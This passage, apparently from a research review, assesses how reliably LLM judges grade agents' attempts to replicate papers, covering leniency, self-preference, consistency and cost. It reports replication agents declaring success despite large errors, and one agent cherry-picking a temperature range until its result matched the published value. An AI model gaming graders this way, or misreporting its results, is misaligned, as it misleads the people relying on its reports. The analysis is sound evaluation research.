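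*SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of code generated from papers, includes a more direct check of its judge. GPT-5.5 scores how well the code matches each claim in the paper, using 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the attempt's score is the average. The developers checked 200 randomly chosen claims by hand and agreed with the judge's score on about 87%. Most disagreements were about whether a core mechanism was incomplete (0.5) or missing (0.25). If every disagreement were one step on the scale and in the same direction, an attempt's score would be off by only about three percentage points on average.

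This is encouraging evidence about a recent judge on real paper reproductions. But the developers verified scores that the judge had already given, and people are more likely to accept a plausible score with an explanation than to arrive at it themselves. The developers also checked claims one at a time, so the check doesn't show whether the averages rank whole attempts in an order that an expert would accept.

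*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared automated and human grades for whole pieces of work, but the work consisted of manuscripts. Six research systems received summaries of eight prize-winning papers from ICML 2025 and wrote papers of their own. Three automated reviewers assessed 37 of the resulting manuscripts and accepted ten. Each of the ten then received three reviews from people with research experience in machine learning. The table shows how closely the automated and human ratings matched. Its intervals are approximate and were calculated from the published correlations, treating the ten manuscripts as independent.

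| Rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.29 | −0.42 to 0.78 |
| Soundness | 0.77 | 0.27 to 0.94 |
| Clarity | 0.39 | −0.32 to 0.82 |
| Contribution | 0.84 | 0.45 to 0.96 |

Gaddipati and colleagues infer that automated reviewers can recognise particular qualities but cannot combine them into a sound overall rating. With only ten manuscripts, the intervals overlap too much to establish that. The selection of manuscripts probably also lowered the overall correlation, because people saw only work that the automated reviewers had accepted, which excluded most of the range over which the two could have agreed. The study also can't show whether people would have accepted any of the 27 rejected manuscripts.

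Despite its name, *MLReplicate* provides weak evidence about replication judges. Two of its eight source papers are position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, writes results without running any code, yet the human reviewers rated its manuscripts slightly better than the others. A replication judge that checked for an execution log would fail such work. Gaddipati and colleagues acknowledge that they did not validate the experiments behind the manuscripts. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on open-ended research, ten experienced reviewers also scored AI-written papers, but they used the same rubric as the benchmark's judge and had access to the code.

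### Rubric error and judge error

When a judge and an expert disagree about a whole attempt, the fault may lie in the rubric or in how the judge applied it. The difference between their scores has two parts:

judge's score − expert's score = (judge's score − R) + (R − expert's score)

R is the score that the attempt would get if someone applied the rubric without mistakes. Judge error is the judge's score minus R, and rubric error is R minus the expert's score. Suppose an expert thinks that an attempt deserves 60%, but the rubric has many easy requirements, so R is 75%. A judge that reports 70% has a judge error of −5 points and a rubric error of +15 points. It would do well in an item-by-item test but still overrate the attempt by ten points. A harsher judge that reported 60% would apply the rubric less accurately but match the expert exactly.

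Tests with a fixed rubric, such as JudgeEval, measure only judge error. *Rubricon* (2026) describes another such test, from outside replication, in which experts and judges checked over 3,400 pairs of a response and an expert-written criterion. Replica's ranking study measures judge error and rubric error together. To separate them, experts would have to score some of the attempts with Claude's rubrics as well as rank them freely. If their rubric scores produced the same order as their free rankings, the remaining disagreement between the experts and the judge would come from judge error.

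Rubric error is a particular concern when a language model writes the rubric. Starace and colleagues needed weeks to write each of PaperBench's rubrics, which is impractical for hundreds of papers. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, tested model-written rubrics for paper reproduction. They had two models write rubrics in four settings, turned the rubrics into checklists, and compared them with expert-written ones on the meaning of the requirements and the resulting scores. Giving the models additional help made the scores match much better, with the best setting close to the human baseline, but improved similarity in meaning less. The generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to different research fields and tended to produce high scores.

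A tendency towards high scores is easy to miss in such a test, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The model-written rubric could rank attempts as an expert's would and still overstate how much of each paper they had reproduced. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Hong and colleagues correlated the scores of only about five repositories for each paper, then averaged the correlations over papers. With five repositories, the correlation between unrelated sets of scores typically differs from zero by about 0.5, so the result for any single paper means little, though the average is more informative.

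Matching requirements is not straightforward either. Hong and colleagues counted two requirements as a match if their cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, exceeded 0.7. Skalnes and colleagues instead used a language model to decide which criteria matched in their experiments on health questions. They found that the overlap between generated and expert rubrics fell from an F1 score of about 0.5 to as low as 0.1 when they changed the definition of a match.

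Skalnes and colleagues propose a different test that is more relevant to Replica's use of rubrics in training. They took answers to 105 health questions and had a model edit each one, with as few changes as possible, until it met every criterion in a generated rubric. They then measured the share of previously failed expert criteria that each edited answer passed. Answers edited to meet Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics did not improve on the expert criteria, and those edited to meet Claude Opus 5's rubrics improved slightly. When the model instead edited answers to fail the generated rubrics, their scores on the expert rubrics fell substantially. This suggests that the generated rubrics can be used to identify worse answers, but satisfying them did little to improve an answer by the experts' standards.

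This comparison comes from outside replication and may not carry over. Replica's rubrics cover five broad dimensions instead of a checklist, and Faraday had to improve across hundreds of tasks without seeing them. But training on a judge's scores pushes an agent towards satisfying a model-written rubric, which worked poorly here. The standard measures of rubric quality did not reveal the problem. The same rubrics did moderately well on those measures, and the score correlations did not differ significantly between the models that wrote the rubrics.

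Rubrics can also omit criticisms that experts would make, and even a perfect judge applying such a rubric would miss them. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended research, had scientists evaluate AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and checked how many of their criticisms the grading rubrics covered. Coverage was 100% for criticisms of the research direction and 94% for major weaknesses, but only 75% for overall quality and impact, with an interval of 52% to 100%.

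*RubricBench* (2026), which covers general tasks, describes a request that was infeasible, where the right response was to say so. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this. The model-written rubric checked for details such as particular software libraries, so it allowed a response that people rejected as misleadingly complete to pass.

The corresponding case in replication is a published result that does not hold up. An agent that runs the experiment properly and finds no effect has done good work. But two of the five things Replica's judge scores are whether the agent's figure matches the original and whether it supports the paper's claim, and this agent's figure will do neither. Falck and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing well-known, highly cited papers. They expect a larger set to include results that don't replicate and to need judges that can recognise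 them.

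## Whether judges are too lenient or too harsh

Suppose a submission meets 50 of 100 leaf requirements. One judge passes all 50 and wrongly passes another 15. A second judge wrongly fails 15 of the 50 and makes no other mistakes. Both have an accuracy and balanced accuracy of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.70, but the first passes 65 leaves and the second only 35. These measures do not distinguish wrongful passes from wrongful fails, so they cannot show whether a judge is lenient or harsh.

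### Measuring direction

The signed mean difference is the judge's score minus the expert's, averaged over submissions. A positive value means that the judge is lenient. The false-pass rate is the share of unmet requirements that the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of met requirements that it fails. If a submission meets a share p of its requirements, and all of them have equal weight, then:

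signed difference = (1 − p) × false-pass rate − p × false-fail rate

The example judge from the first section, with a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.875, has a false-fail rate of 25% and a false-pass rate of 12.5%. It scores a submission that meets 20% of its requirements five percentage points too high, and one that meets 50% about six points too low. Whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh therefore depends on the share of requirements the submission meets as well as on the judge's error rates.

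The average signed difference can also be near zero even when a judge makes large errors. A judge that marked half the solutions ten points too high and the other half ten points too low would have an average difference of zero. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge's average was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average, but the highest and lowest human marks for the same solution were typically 23.9 points apart.

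PaperBench's published figures are weaker evidence of whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh than they seem. When precision and recall are calculated in the ordinary way, recall divided by precision equals the number of leaves the judge passes divided by the number the human graders pass. If the JudgeEval figures were calculated this way, o3-mini's precision and recall of 0.83 would mean that it passed as many leaves as the human graders did, and o1-mini's precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.76 would mean that it passed about 11% fewer.

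But Starace and colleagues averaged the figures over five papers, so leniency on one paper could offset harshness on another. They may also have averaged over the two verdicts, pass and fail, in which case the figures would not show whether the judge was too lenient or too harsh. With that averaging, the two judges in the opening example would both have a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.85. Similarly, if half the leaves were met, a judge with a false-pass rate of 23% and a false-fail rate of 11% would score 0.83 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, exactly as o3-mini did. A judge with the two rates reversed would get the same scores, although the first would pass six leaves too many in every 100 and the second six too few. Starace and colleagues published neither rate, so it is unknown whether their judge was too lenient or too harsh.

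### A harsh judge in materials science

The closest direct evidence on whether judges are too lenient or too harsh comes from a neighbouring field. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from published papers. An agent receives a claim and the paper, sometimes with code or data, and has to produce evidence for or against the claim. An agentic judge then inspects the files and the record of the run, using an expert's step-by-step procedure that the agent never sees. The judge scores the attempt from 1 (failed) to 5 (fully reproduced), and 4 or higher counts as a success.

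To check the judge, Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 runs on the scale it used. Each expert had written the study the agent was trying to reproduce, and saw neither the agent's conclusions nor the judge's score. The weighted kappa in the table penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.

| Task | Runs | Weighted kappa | Identical scores | Judge minus expert |
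|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce from the paper | 15 | 0.592 | 67% | −0.600 |
| Reproduce with essential code, data or models supplied | 13 | 0.698 | 77% | −0.154 |
| Interpret supplied simulation outputs | 12 | 0.833 | 92% | −0.167 |
| All | 40 | 0.689 | 78% | −0.325 |

The judge gave the same score as the expert in 31 runs, a lower score in eight and a higher score in one. In five of the eight, the expert gave a 3, for a partial reproduction, and the judge gave a 1. These five runs account for most of the average difference. The judge was stricter on average mainly because it occasionally gave no credit for work that the expert considered half successful, not because it scored every run slightly lower.

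The judge was also harsh when deciding whether runs had succeeded. It failed two of the 15 runs that experts considered successful and passed none of the 25 that they considered unsuccessful. With so few runs, the false-fail rate could be from about 2% to 40%, and the false-pass rate could be as high as 14%. If the runs are independent, a 95% interval for the average difference of −0.325 is about −0.60 to −0.05. The judge was probably harsh overall, but its greater harshness on tasks that started from the paper could be due to chance.

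After talking to the experts, Huang and colleagues suggest that materials scientists give credit for recovering the core workflow or making sensible progress because they know how hard such work is to reproduce. The judge applied the rubric more strictly than the experts did when exact results or details of the method were missing. Its prompt encouraged this, since it included instructions to score only what the record and files documented and not to assume that the agent had done anything else. On this account, the experts may have been more generous than the written scale. If so, the judge was harsher than they were but did not necessarily misapply the rubric.

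The tasks that start from the paper are the most similar to PaperBench's, where agents may not use the original code. But most of the harshness came from disagreements about partial credit on a single five-point score. A PaperBench judge marks each leaf of the rubric pass or fail, so the same strictness might lead it to fail scattered leaves that should pass, or might have no effect.

### A lenient judge of spreadsheets

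MBABench-2.0, the benchmark of financial spreadsheets, points the other way. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had experts grade 12 attempts by four agents and compared 1,152 of the judge's verdicts with theirs. The judge, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, wrongly failed 1.82% of the criteria that the spreadsheets satisfied and wrongly passed 11.1% of those that they violated. (The paper treats finding a violation as a positive result, so its "false positive rate" is what this report calls the false-fail rate.)

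The judge's false-pass rate is six times its false-fail rate, but satisfied criteria outnumbered violated ones by roughly four to one, so it made the two kinds of error almost equally often. The published figures imply about 24 wrong passes and 17 wrong failures. Together, these errors raised the share of passed criteria by only 0.6 percentage points. On spreadsheets that satisfied half of their criteria, the same error rates would raise it by nearly five points.

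Poeltl and colleagues also had a judge built on a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, regrade 303 attempts. Its scores were 1.91 points lower on average, out of 100. In 60% of the judges' disagreements about a criterion, Fable reported a violation and the first judge did not. Since the first judge was known to miss violations, many of the extra ones Fable reported were probably real, but the researchers do not report checking them against the experts' grades.

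### What makes a judge harsh

The clearest cause of harshness in PaperBench's design is missing evidence. SimpleJudge can fail a correct implementation when the file needed to grade it does not fit in the prompt.

*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found related errors in a simpler setting, where judges assessed short pieces of code and tests determined which were correct. In 19% of the cases where a judge wrongly rejected code that passed the tests, it had misinterpreted a statement in the code. In others, it rejected the code for using something defined outside the code it was shown, or for a quality other than correctness. In a few cases the tests were at fault, and the judge was right to reject the code.

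Reading a requirement too literally has a similar effect. For example, a rubric might require a learning rate of 0.001, and a submission might rely on a library's default of 0.001 without stating the number. An expert who knew the library would pass the leaf, but a judge looking for the number could fail it. AutoMat's rule against assuming undocumented steps would make this error more likely, although it also protects against crediting work that an agent never did.

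### What makes a judge lenient

In the code study, the most common cause of wrong passes (37%) was incorrect behaviour that the judge did not detect, such as a missing check that the description explicitly required. Another 32% occurred because the judge lacked context showing that a correct solution needed particular objects from elsewhere in the project, so it accepted code that looked complete. Missing context can therefore cause both wrong passes and wrong failures. SimpleJudge's instruction to fail anything missing should make wrong failures more likely, but only when the judge detects that something is missing.

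Confident documentation could also make a judge lenient. In AutoMat, the judge recorded overconfident self-assessments in 7% to 21% of runs, depending on the agent. In some of these, the agent declared success despite large numerical errors. The percentages are rough, because the judge's labels for such failures agreed only moderately with the experts' labels. The judge was still harsh overall, perhaps because it could compare the agent's claims with the files and the reference procedure. SimpleJudge has no reference procedure to check a README against. Researchers could measure the effect of documentation by giving a judge the same code with an accurate README and with an exaggerated one.

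Judges are also likely to be lenient when an attempt meets the most visible part of a requirement. One AutoMat claim was that a model predicted the phases of certain alloys with an accuracy of about 0.89 within a given temperature range. The agent mistook another column of the data for temperature, tried several ranges and kept the result closest to the published one, 0.8894. The run received full marks for the accuracy of its result and only 2 out of 5 for scientific rigour, but its overall score was still 4, which counted as a success. The low mark for rigour shows that the flaw was at least partly noticed, but it had little effect on the overall score.

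### Tests with planted defects

Researchers can measure false passes more directly by inserting a fault into good work and checking whether a judge finds it, because they know the correct verdict in advance. Nobody appears to have published such a test on attempts to replicate machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues graded altered versions of authors' code by hand, but did not report which faults the judge missed.

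A judge's score can depend heavily on the kind of fault, as a test on data science projects shows. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, made seven copies of a project, each with one fault. Seven models, given a record of what happened when the code ran, then graded each copy three times. The unchanged project averaged 95%. Fabricated data, for which the rubric set a score of zero, lowered the average to 14%, although one model still gave that copy full marks. None of the other faults, which included a false headline result and mismatches between the paper and the code, lowered the average below 90%.

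These small drops do not prove that the judges missed the faults, because the rubric had 26 items and a local fault should affect only a few of them. They do show that a high overall score is weak evidence that the main result is correct, since the false headline result lowered the project's score by only three points on average. The test used a single project, so other projects could give different results.

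Planted faults may be easier to find than the mistakes agents actually make. The MBABench-2.0 judge missed 3.4% of planted violations but 11.1% of the violations experts found in real attempts. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that checks answers to database questions before releasing them. The checks that relied on a language model withheld 70–90% of answers with planted errors, but the system as a whole withheld only 43.7% of its model's own wrong answers. It also withheld about a third or more of the unaltered correct answers, so it was not uniformly lenient.

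One likely reason for the gap is that a planted fault is inconsistent with the rest of the work, while an agent that misunderstands a method may repeat its misunderstanding in the code, the log and the README. A judge's false-pass rate on planted faults therefore probably underestimates its rate on agents' submissions.

### Preference for a judge's own model family

A judge can be lenient toward some agents and not others. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on pass-or-fail requirements that a program could check. They divided each judge's false-pass rate on its own model's work by its rate on unrelated models' work. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 12% of its own model's failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures would have a ratio of 1.5.

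On coding problems, the ratio was clearly above 1 for eight of 12 judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.78 and GPT-5 at about 20. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than its size suggests, because 97% of its verdicts were correct and a ratio between two small error rates can be very large. On simple instructions such as avoiding commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1 and few were statistically significant. A majority vote among five judges from different families reduced the preference but did not eliminate it.

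The main difficulty is separating favouritism from shared blind spots. A model that doesn't notice a bug while writing code may not notice it while grading either. A strong model's failures may also be subtler than a weak model's, which would make them harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues report that the preference remains when they control for difficulty and the quality of the judge. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier findings by comparing how judges voted on their own answers and on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total measured preference. Poor judgement therefore explains many individual cases, but not most of the overall effect.

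Alexander's results show why the distinction is hard to make. On average, models scored their own final projects about nine points higher than the other six graders did. Fixed differences in how generous or strict the graders were would cancel out over the seven models, so they can't explain this gap. The models may have favoured their own work, or the weaker models, which wrote the most flawed projects, may also have been the worst at recognising the flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its own work 37 points higher than the others did, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own seven points lower.

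Studies of particular judges have also found little or no preference:

- In MBABench-2.0, the Fable agent trailed the GPT-6 Astra agent by 11.28 points under the GPT judge and by 11.58 under the Fable judge. Favouritism would have narrowed the gap under the Fable judge.
- In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a DeepSeek judge passed fewer proofs than experts did for all three models that had written them. The shortfall was 2.8 percentage points for another DeepSeek model, 4.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.9 for o3. This order is what favouritism would produce, but the sample was too small to establish it.
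- *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, found that removing the judge from a model's own family changed that model's score by at most 0.006, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges were nevertheless very lenient, accepting 90–97% of the incorrect steps in most models' work.

A related bias could affect comparisons between agents and people. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews by people above those by AI systems. A judge built on a Qwen model reversed this, giving human work an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, of 310 and GPT-5.2's work 2,490. Code is less likely than prose to be judged on its fluency, but PaperBench uses one judge for both its agents and its human baseline. That judge is an OpenAI model, as were several of the agents it graded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the main experiment, so any preference for OpenAI's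 models was too small to change which company's model won, but it could still have raised their scores.

### No single direction across studies

Other comparisons with human graders also differ on whether judges are too lenient or too harsh. Alexander had the same seven models grade 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. All seven were harsher than the assistants, by 6.3 to 48.1 points out of 100. Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than the assistants on average, yet its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, 0.74. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest average difference but the lowest correlation, 0.46. The models did not see a record of the code running, and the assistants may have been generous to students who were still learning, so the models may not be the only cause of the gap.

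In *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which concerns agents that analyse brain scans, a human check of 272 verdicts found 11 disagreements, all small. Overall, the judges erred on the strict side. But in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a GPT-4o judge scored AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam higher than the human examiners did every time, and largely overlooked the weaknesses the examiners found in the legal reasoning.

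Judges were too harsh in some of these studies and too lenient in others. They tended to be harsh when people gave credit for effort or partial progress, and lenient when the main task was to find a fault in plausible work. The proof-grading study is an exception, since its judge had to find faults and was still slightly harsh. A judge grading a replication attempt might make both errors, refusing credit for an incomplete experiment that an expert would consider useful and passing a loss function with a subtle mistake.

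Researchers therefore need to use replication attempts to measure whether a judge is too lenient or too harsh, with separate results for each leaf type and each agent. Starace and colleagues already have expert verdicts for JudgeEval, so they could show which way the judge errs on their prepared attempts by publishing the numbers of wrong passes and wrong failures for each paper. Experts would also have to grade some of the agents' own submissions to show which way it errs on those.

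## Repeated grading, changes of judge model, and cost

Some checks on a judge don't require expert labels, which are expensive. Researchers can have a judge grade the same submission several times, or have a second model grade it, and see how often the verdicts differ. Frequent differences reveal a problem, but consistent verdicts don't establish that the judge is accurate, because it can make the same mistake every time.

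### Grading the same work again

Scores vary from run to run because language models choose their words partly at random. An agentic judge may also open different files or rerun different experiments each time. Falck and colleagues measured this variation for the judge they used to train Faraday, their replication agent. They took 16 groups of eight attempts from between steps 430 and 461 of training, with all the attempts in a group at the same task. Their rubric judge and their plain-prompt judge scored every attempt eight times.

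For each group, they calculated how much of the variance in scores came from the judge's inconsistency. A standard formula for this noise share is:

noise share = (σ² / m) / (s² + σ² / m)

Here σ² is the variance of repeated scores for one attempt, s² is the variance between the attempts' long-run average scores, and m is the number of gradings averaged. If σ² and s² are equal, noise accounts for 50% of the total variance with one grading, 25% with three and 11% with eight.

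The rubric judge needed three gradings per attempt to reach the noise share that the plain-prompt judge reached with eight. By the formula, the plain-prompt judge was therefore about 2.7 times as noisy, relative to the differences it found between attempts. Noise affects training because Faraday learned from how each attempt scored relative to the others in its group. When the eight attempts in a group are similar, noise can determine which ones the training rewards. Each update used 80 attempts, which took 240 gradings with the rubric judge and would have taken 640 with the plain-prompt judge for the same noise share.

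A low noise share does not mean that the scores are right, because s² in the formula is the spread of the judge's own average scores, which includes any consistent bias. If a judge always added 0.2 for a tidy write-up, and only some attempts had one, s² would rise and the judge would appear less noisy.

Judges that answer narrow yes-or-no questions can be far more stable. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a software engineering benchmark, not on paper replication. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of 30 answers to questions about codebases five times, against 510 rubric items in total. It gave the same verdict all five times on all but about four items (99.2% agreement), and the average kappa between runs was 0.983.

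Opus agreed less with human graders than with itself across repeated runs. On a separate set of 200 verdicts, its kappa with human graders was 0.88, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of Opus's disagreements with people would therefore probably recur in every run, so regrading would not reveal them. Three newer judges had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with one another on 1,306 verdicts.

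Stability also depends on the model and the grading scale. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five judges score a sample of texts three times each. The table shows how often two runs of the same judge gave different scores.

| Judge | News summaries, scored 1 to 5 | Medical conversations, pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.6% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.2% | 2.5% |
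| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% | 0.0% |

Haiku, the smallest Claude model, was the most consistent, probably because it ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. All five judges were more consistent on the pass-or-fail task. That task used different texts, but it also had fewer grade levels, which leaves fewer ways for repeated grades to differ.

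Starace and colleagues do not report how consistently SimpleJudge, PaperBench's judge, grades the same submission across repeated runs. Grading each rubric leaf as pass or fail should make it more consistent, but its long prompts and its file-ranking step, which may select different files each time, should make it less so. Random changes in leaf grades would have little effect on a submission's overall score. For example, if two runs disagreed on 5% of 400 equally weighted leaves, independently and in random directions, the replication scores would typically differ by about one percentage point.

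### Changing the judge model

Grading with a second judge model can reveal errors that the first one repeats in every run. The largest recent test of this kind is *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, November 2026). Its agents carry out one step of a researcher's unfinished project, such as repairing a training script, rather than replicating a paper, and a judge checks the result against a list of pass-or-fail items. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, graded the same work on the same 9,874 items.

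| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| Total | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The two judges, DeepSeek and Qwen, agreed on 92.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.717. DeepSeek was the stricter judge in 648 of their 715 disagreements and Qwen in 67, whereas equally strict judges would have split them about evenly. The high overall agreement comes mostly from items that both passed. Qwen passed 37% of the 1,764 items that DeepSeek failed.

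Without human labels, nobody can tell whether DeepSeek was too harsh or Qwen too lenient, and Lin and colleagues name human annotation as the next step. The table does set a minimum for the errors. When two judges disagree on a pass-or-fail item with a right answer, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 7.2%, and at least one judge was wrong on 3.6% of items or more. The table sets no maximum, because both judges may be wrong on items where they agree.

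Changing the judge affected the ranking of agents much less than their scores. Lin and colleagues ranked seven agents on 20 tasks by the share of items passed. Qwen's and DeepSeek's rankings had a correlation of 0.964, meaning that two adjacent agents swapped places. The ranking from the benchmark's usual judge, GLM-5.3, differed from Qwen's by one such swap and from DeepSeek's by two, although GLM's scores were older and did not come from exactly matched inputs. All three judges put GPT-6.1-Sol first. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.952 to 0.903 when an agent got credit only for tasks on which it passed every item.

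Changing the judge moved scores by more than many of the gaps between agents. Qwen passed 88.0% of items and DeepSeek 82.1%, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. In the benchmark's main results, the first and third agents were only 3.5 points apart. A developer who graded a new agent with the more lenient judge and compared it with published scores from the stricter one could therefore report progress that had not happened. Raghavendra and colleagues, like Inspect Evals, advise developers to use the same judge for all comparisons. Under that advice, replacing PaperBench's o3-mini judge with a better one would require regrading the old submissions.

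### Why consistency is not correctness

A judge that fails every leaf without reading anything is perfectly consistent, but it isn't grading well. *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026) shows that real judges can come surprisingly close to this, though it tested them on chat answers rather than replication attempts. The study collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, nearly all of them choices between two answers. To measure consistency, it had 16 of the judges repeat each comparison three to five times at temperature 0, with response caching off so each run was new. To measure bias, it showed each pair of answers in both orders. A fair judge should choose the same answer in either order, so the answer shown first should win half the time.

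Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency of the 16 judges, at 0.992 out of 1, but its results were 19.2 percentage points from an even split between the two positions. Its kappa was only 0.289 on the benchmark with objectively correct answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988, and its results were 12.5 points from an even split.

The paper calls this a paradox and describes the most reproducible judges as among the least valid, but its results do not support so general a statement. Only these two judges met the study's thresholds for both high consistency and strong bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly as consistent, at 0.977, and had a kappa of 0.841 on the same objective benchmark. A judge can be highly consistent whether its judgement is good or bad, so consistency is weak evidence of validity.

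SimpleJudge grades one submission at a time, so it cannot favour whichever submission comes first. It could still have similar biases, such as giving more weight to files near the start of its prompt. Researchers could test this without human labels by shuffling or renaming a submission's files and checking that every verdict stays the same.

Agreement between different judges is stronger evidence than agreement between runs, but it can also mislead. Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree more with each other would also make them agree more with people. They split the rubrics for three datasets into criteria and found the ones that five judges disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote these criteria to make them clearer, without seeing human labels. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria in the same way. The judges scored everything under six versions of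 the rubrics, which took 129,770 requests.

The rewriting reliably raised agreement among the judges on only one of the three datasets, a set of news summaries, where Krippendorff's alpha rose by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). The gain was 0.074 compared with the control, so the choice of criteria mattered and not just the rewriting. Agreement with expert ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, did not change reliably on any of the three datasets. On the news summaries it changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

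The study shows that judges can become measurably more alike without a matching gain in accuracy, although clearer criteria may still help slightly, since the interval for the experts includes a small improvement. Han and Kim suggest a plausible reason. When a criterion has two possible meanings, a rewrite may settle on one of them, and the judges' answers don't show which one the human raters had in mind. For example, if a replication rubric requires an agent to have "tuned the baseline", judges could all learn to accept a search over two settings when the paper's author meant a full search. The authors' clarifications in PaperBench's addenda supply the information that this method lacks.

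In one of Han and Kim's preliminary checks, the judges Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both wrongly passed a response in a medical conversation. The criterion prohibited asking the user for more information, but the response consisted entirely of such questions. Haiku's explanation correctly described the response as failing, but its recorded verdict was a pass. Haiku's verdicts hardly ever changed between runs, so repeating the request would probably have produced the same mistake.

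Some tests without human labels do measure correctness, because the right answer is known in advance. When building ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues had the judge grade an empty submission, which should score close to zero, and a complete-looking one with fabricated contents, which should score clearly below real attempts. These tests can catch a judge that grades on appearance, but they are too coarse to show whether it would detect one wrong term in a loss function.

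### What it costs to grade a submission

Starace and colleagues estimate that SimpleJudge reads about 50 million tokens and writes about 2 million to grade one submission. For an average rubric of 416 leaves, that is about 120,000 tokens read and 4,800 written per leaf. In early 2025, OpenAI charged $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, so the bill comes to:

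50 × $1.10 + 2 × $4.40 = $63.80

This is close to the published average of $66. The same calculation for o1, at $15 and $60, gives $870, against a published $830. The table lists the published costs and the F1 scores from JudgeEval. The last two columns are calculated from an average rubric and from the 646 runs behind PaperBench's results.

| Grader | F1 score | Cost per submission | Cost per leaf | Cost of 646 runs |
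|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 | $0.02 | $5,000 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 | $0.16 | $43,000 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 | $0.17 | $47,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 | $0.29 | $78,000 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 | $2.00 | $536,000 |
| Human expert | assumed perfect | $1,200 (assumed) | $2.88 | $775,000 |

The cost of human grading is based on 12 hours of work at $100 an hour, or 1.7 minutes per leaf. That seems optimistic, since grading took longer in the early trials. At 30 hours, an expert would cost $3,000, so the judge's cost advantage is probably larger than the table shows.

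The choice of judge model also determines how expensive grading is relative to the attempt being graded. A 12-hour attempt by an agent built on o1 cost about $400 in model fees. Grading it with o3-mini added a sixth to that, while grading it with o1 would have cost twice as much as the attempt.

Newer models do not necessarily cost less. The next table applies the April 2026 input prices listed in *Reliability without Validity* to SimpleJudge's 50 million input tokens. Output prices vary, but at five times the input price, the 2 million output tokens would add 20% to the input cost.

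| Judge model | Price per million input tokens | Input cost | Total, if output costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.15 | $7.50 | $9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | $0.56 | $28 | $34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $100 | $120 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $125 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $250 | $300 |

GPT-5.4, the best judge of coding work in RuVerBench, would cost about twice as much as o3-mini did, but less than a fifth as much as o1. These estimates assume that each model reads and writes as much as the 2025 judges did, so a model that reasons at greater length before each verdict would cost more.

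Input accounts for most of the cost because SimpleJudge resends the paper and files for every leaf. Developers charge less for text that a model has recently processed (prompt caching), but the published estimate does not include this discount. SimpleJudge's prompt puts the paper and files before the requirement, so when the whole submission fits in the context window, most of the prompt is the same for every leaf of a given type. Caching could then reduce the cost without changing what the judge reads. It would help less with large submissions, for which the judge selects different files for each leaf. Han and Kim added caching to their study but later removed it because the discount was not guaranteed for requests sent in bulk. They still paid only $236.69 for all their requests, or 0.18 cents each, mainly because their texts were much shorter than a code repository.

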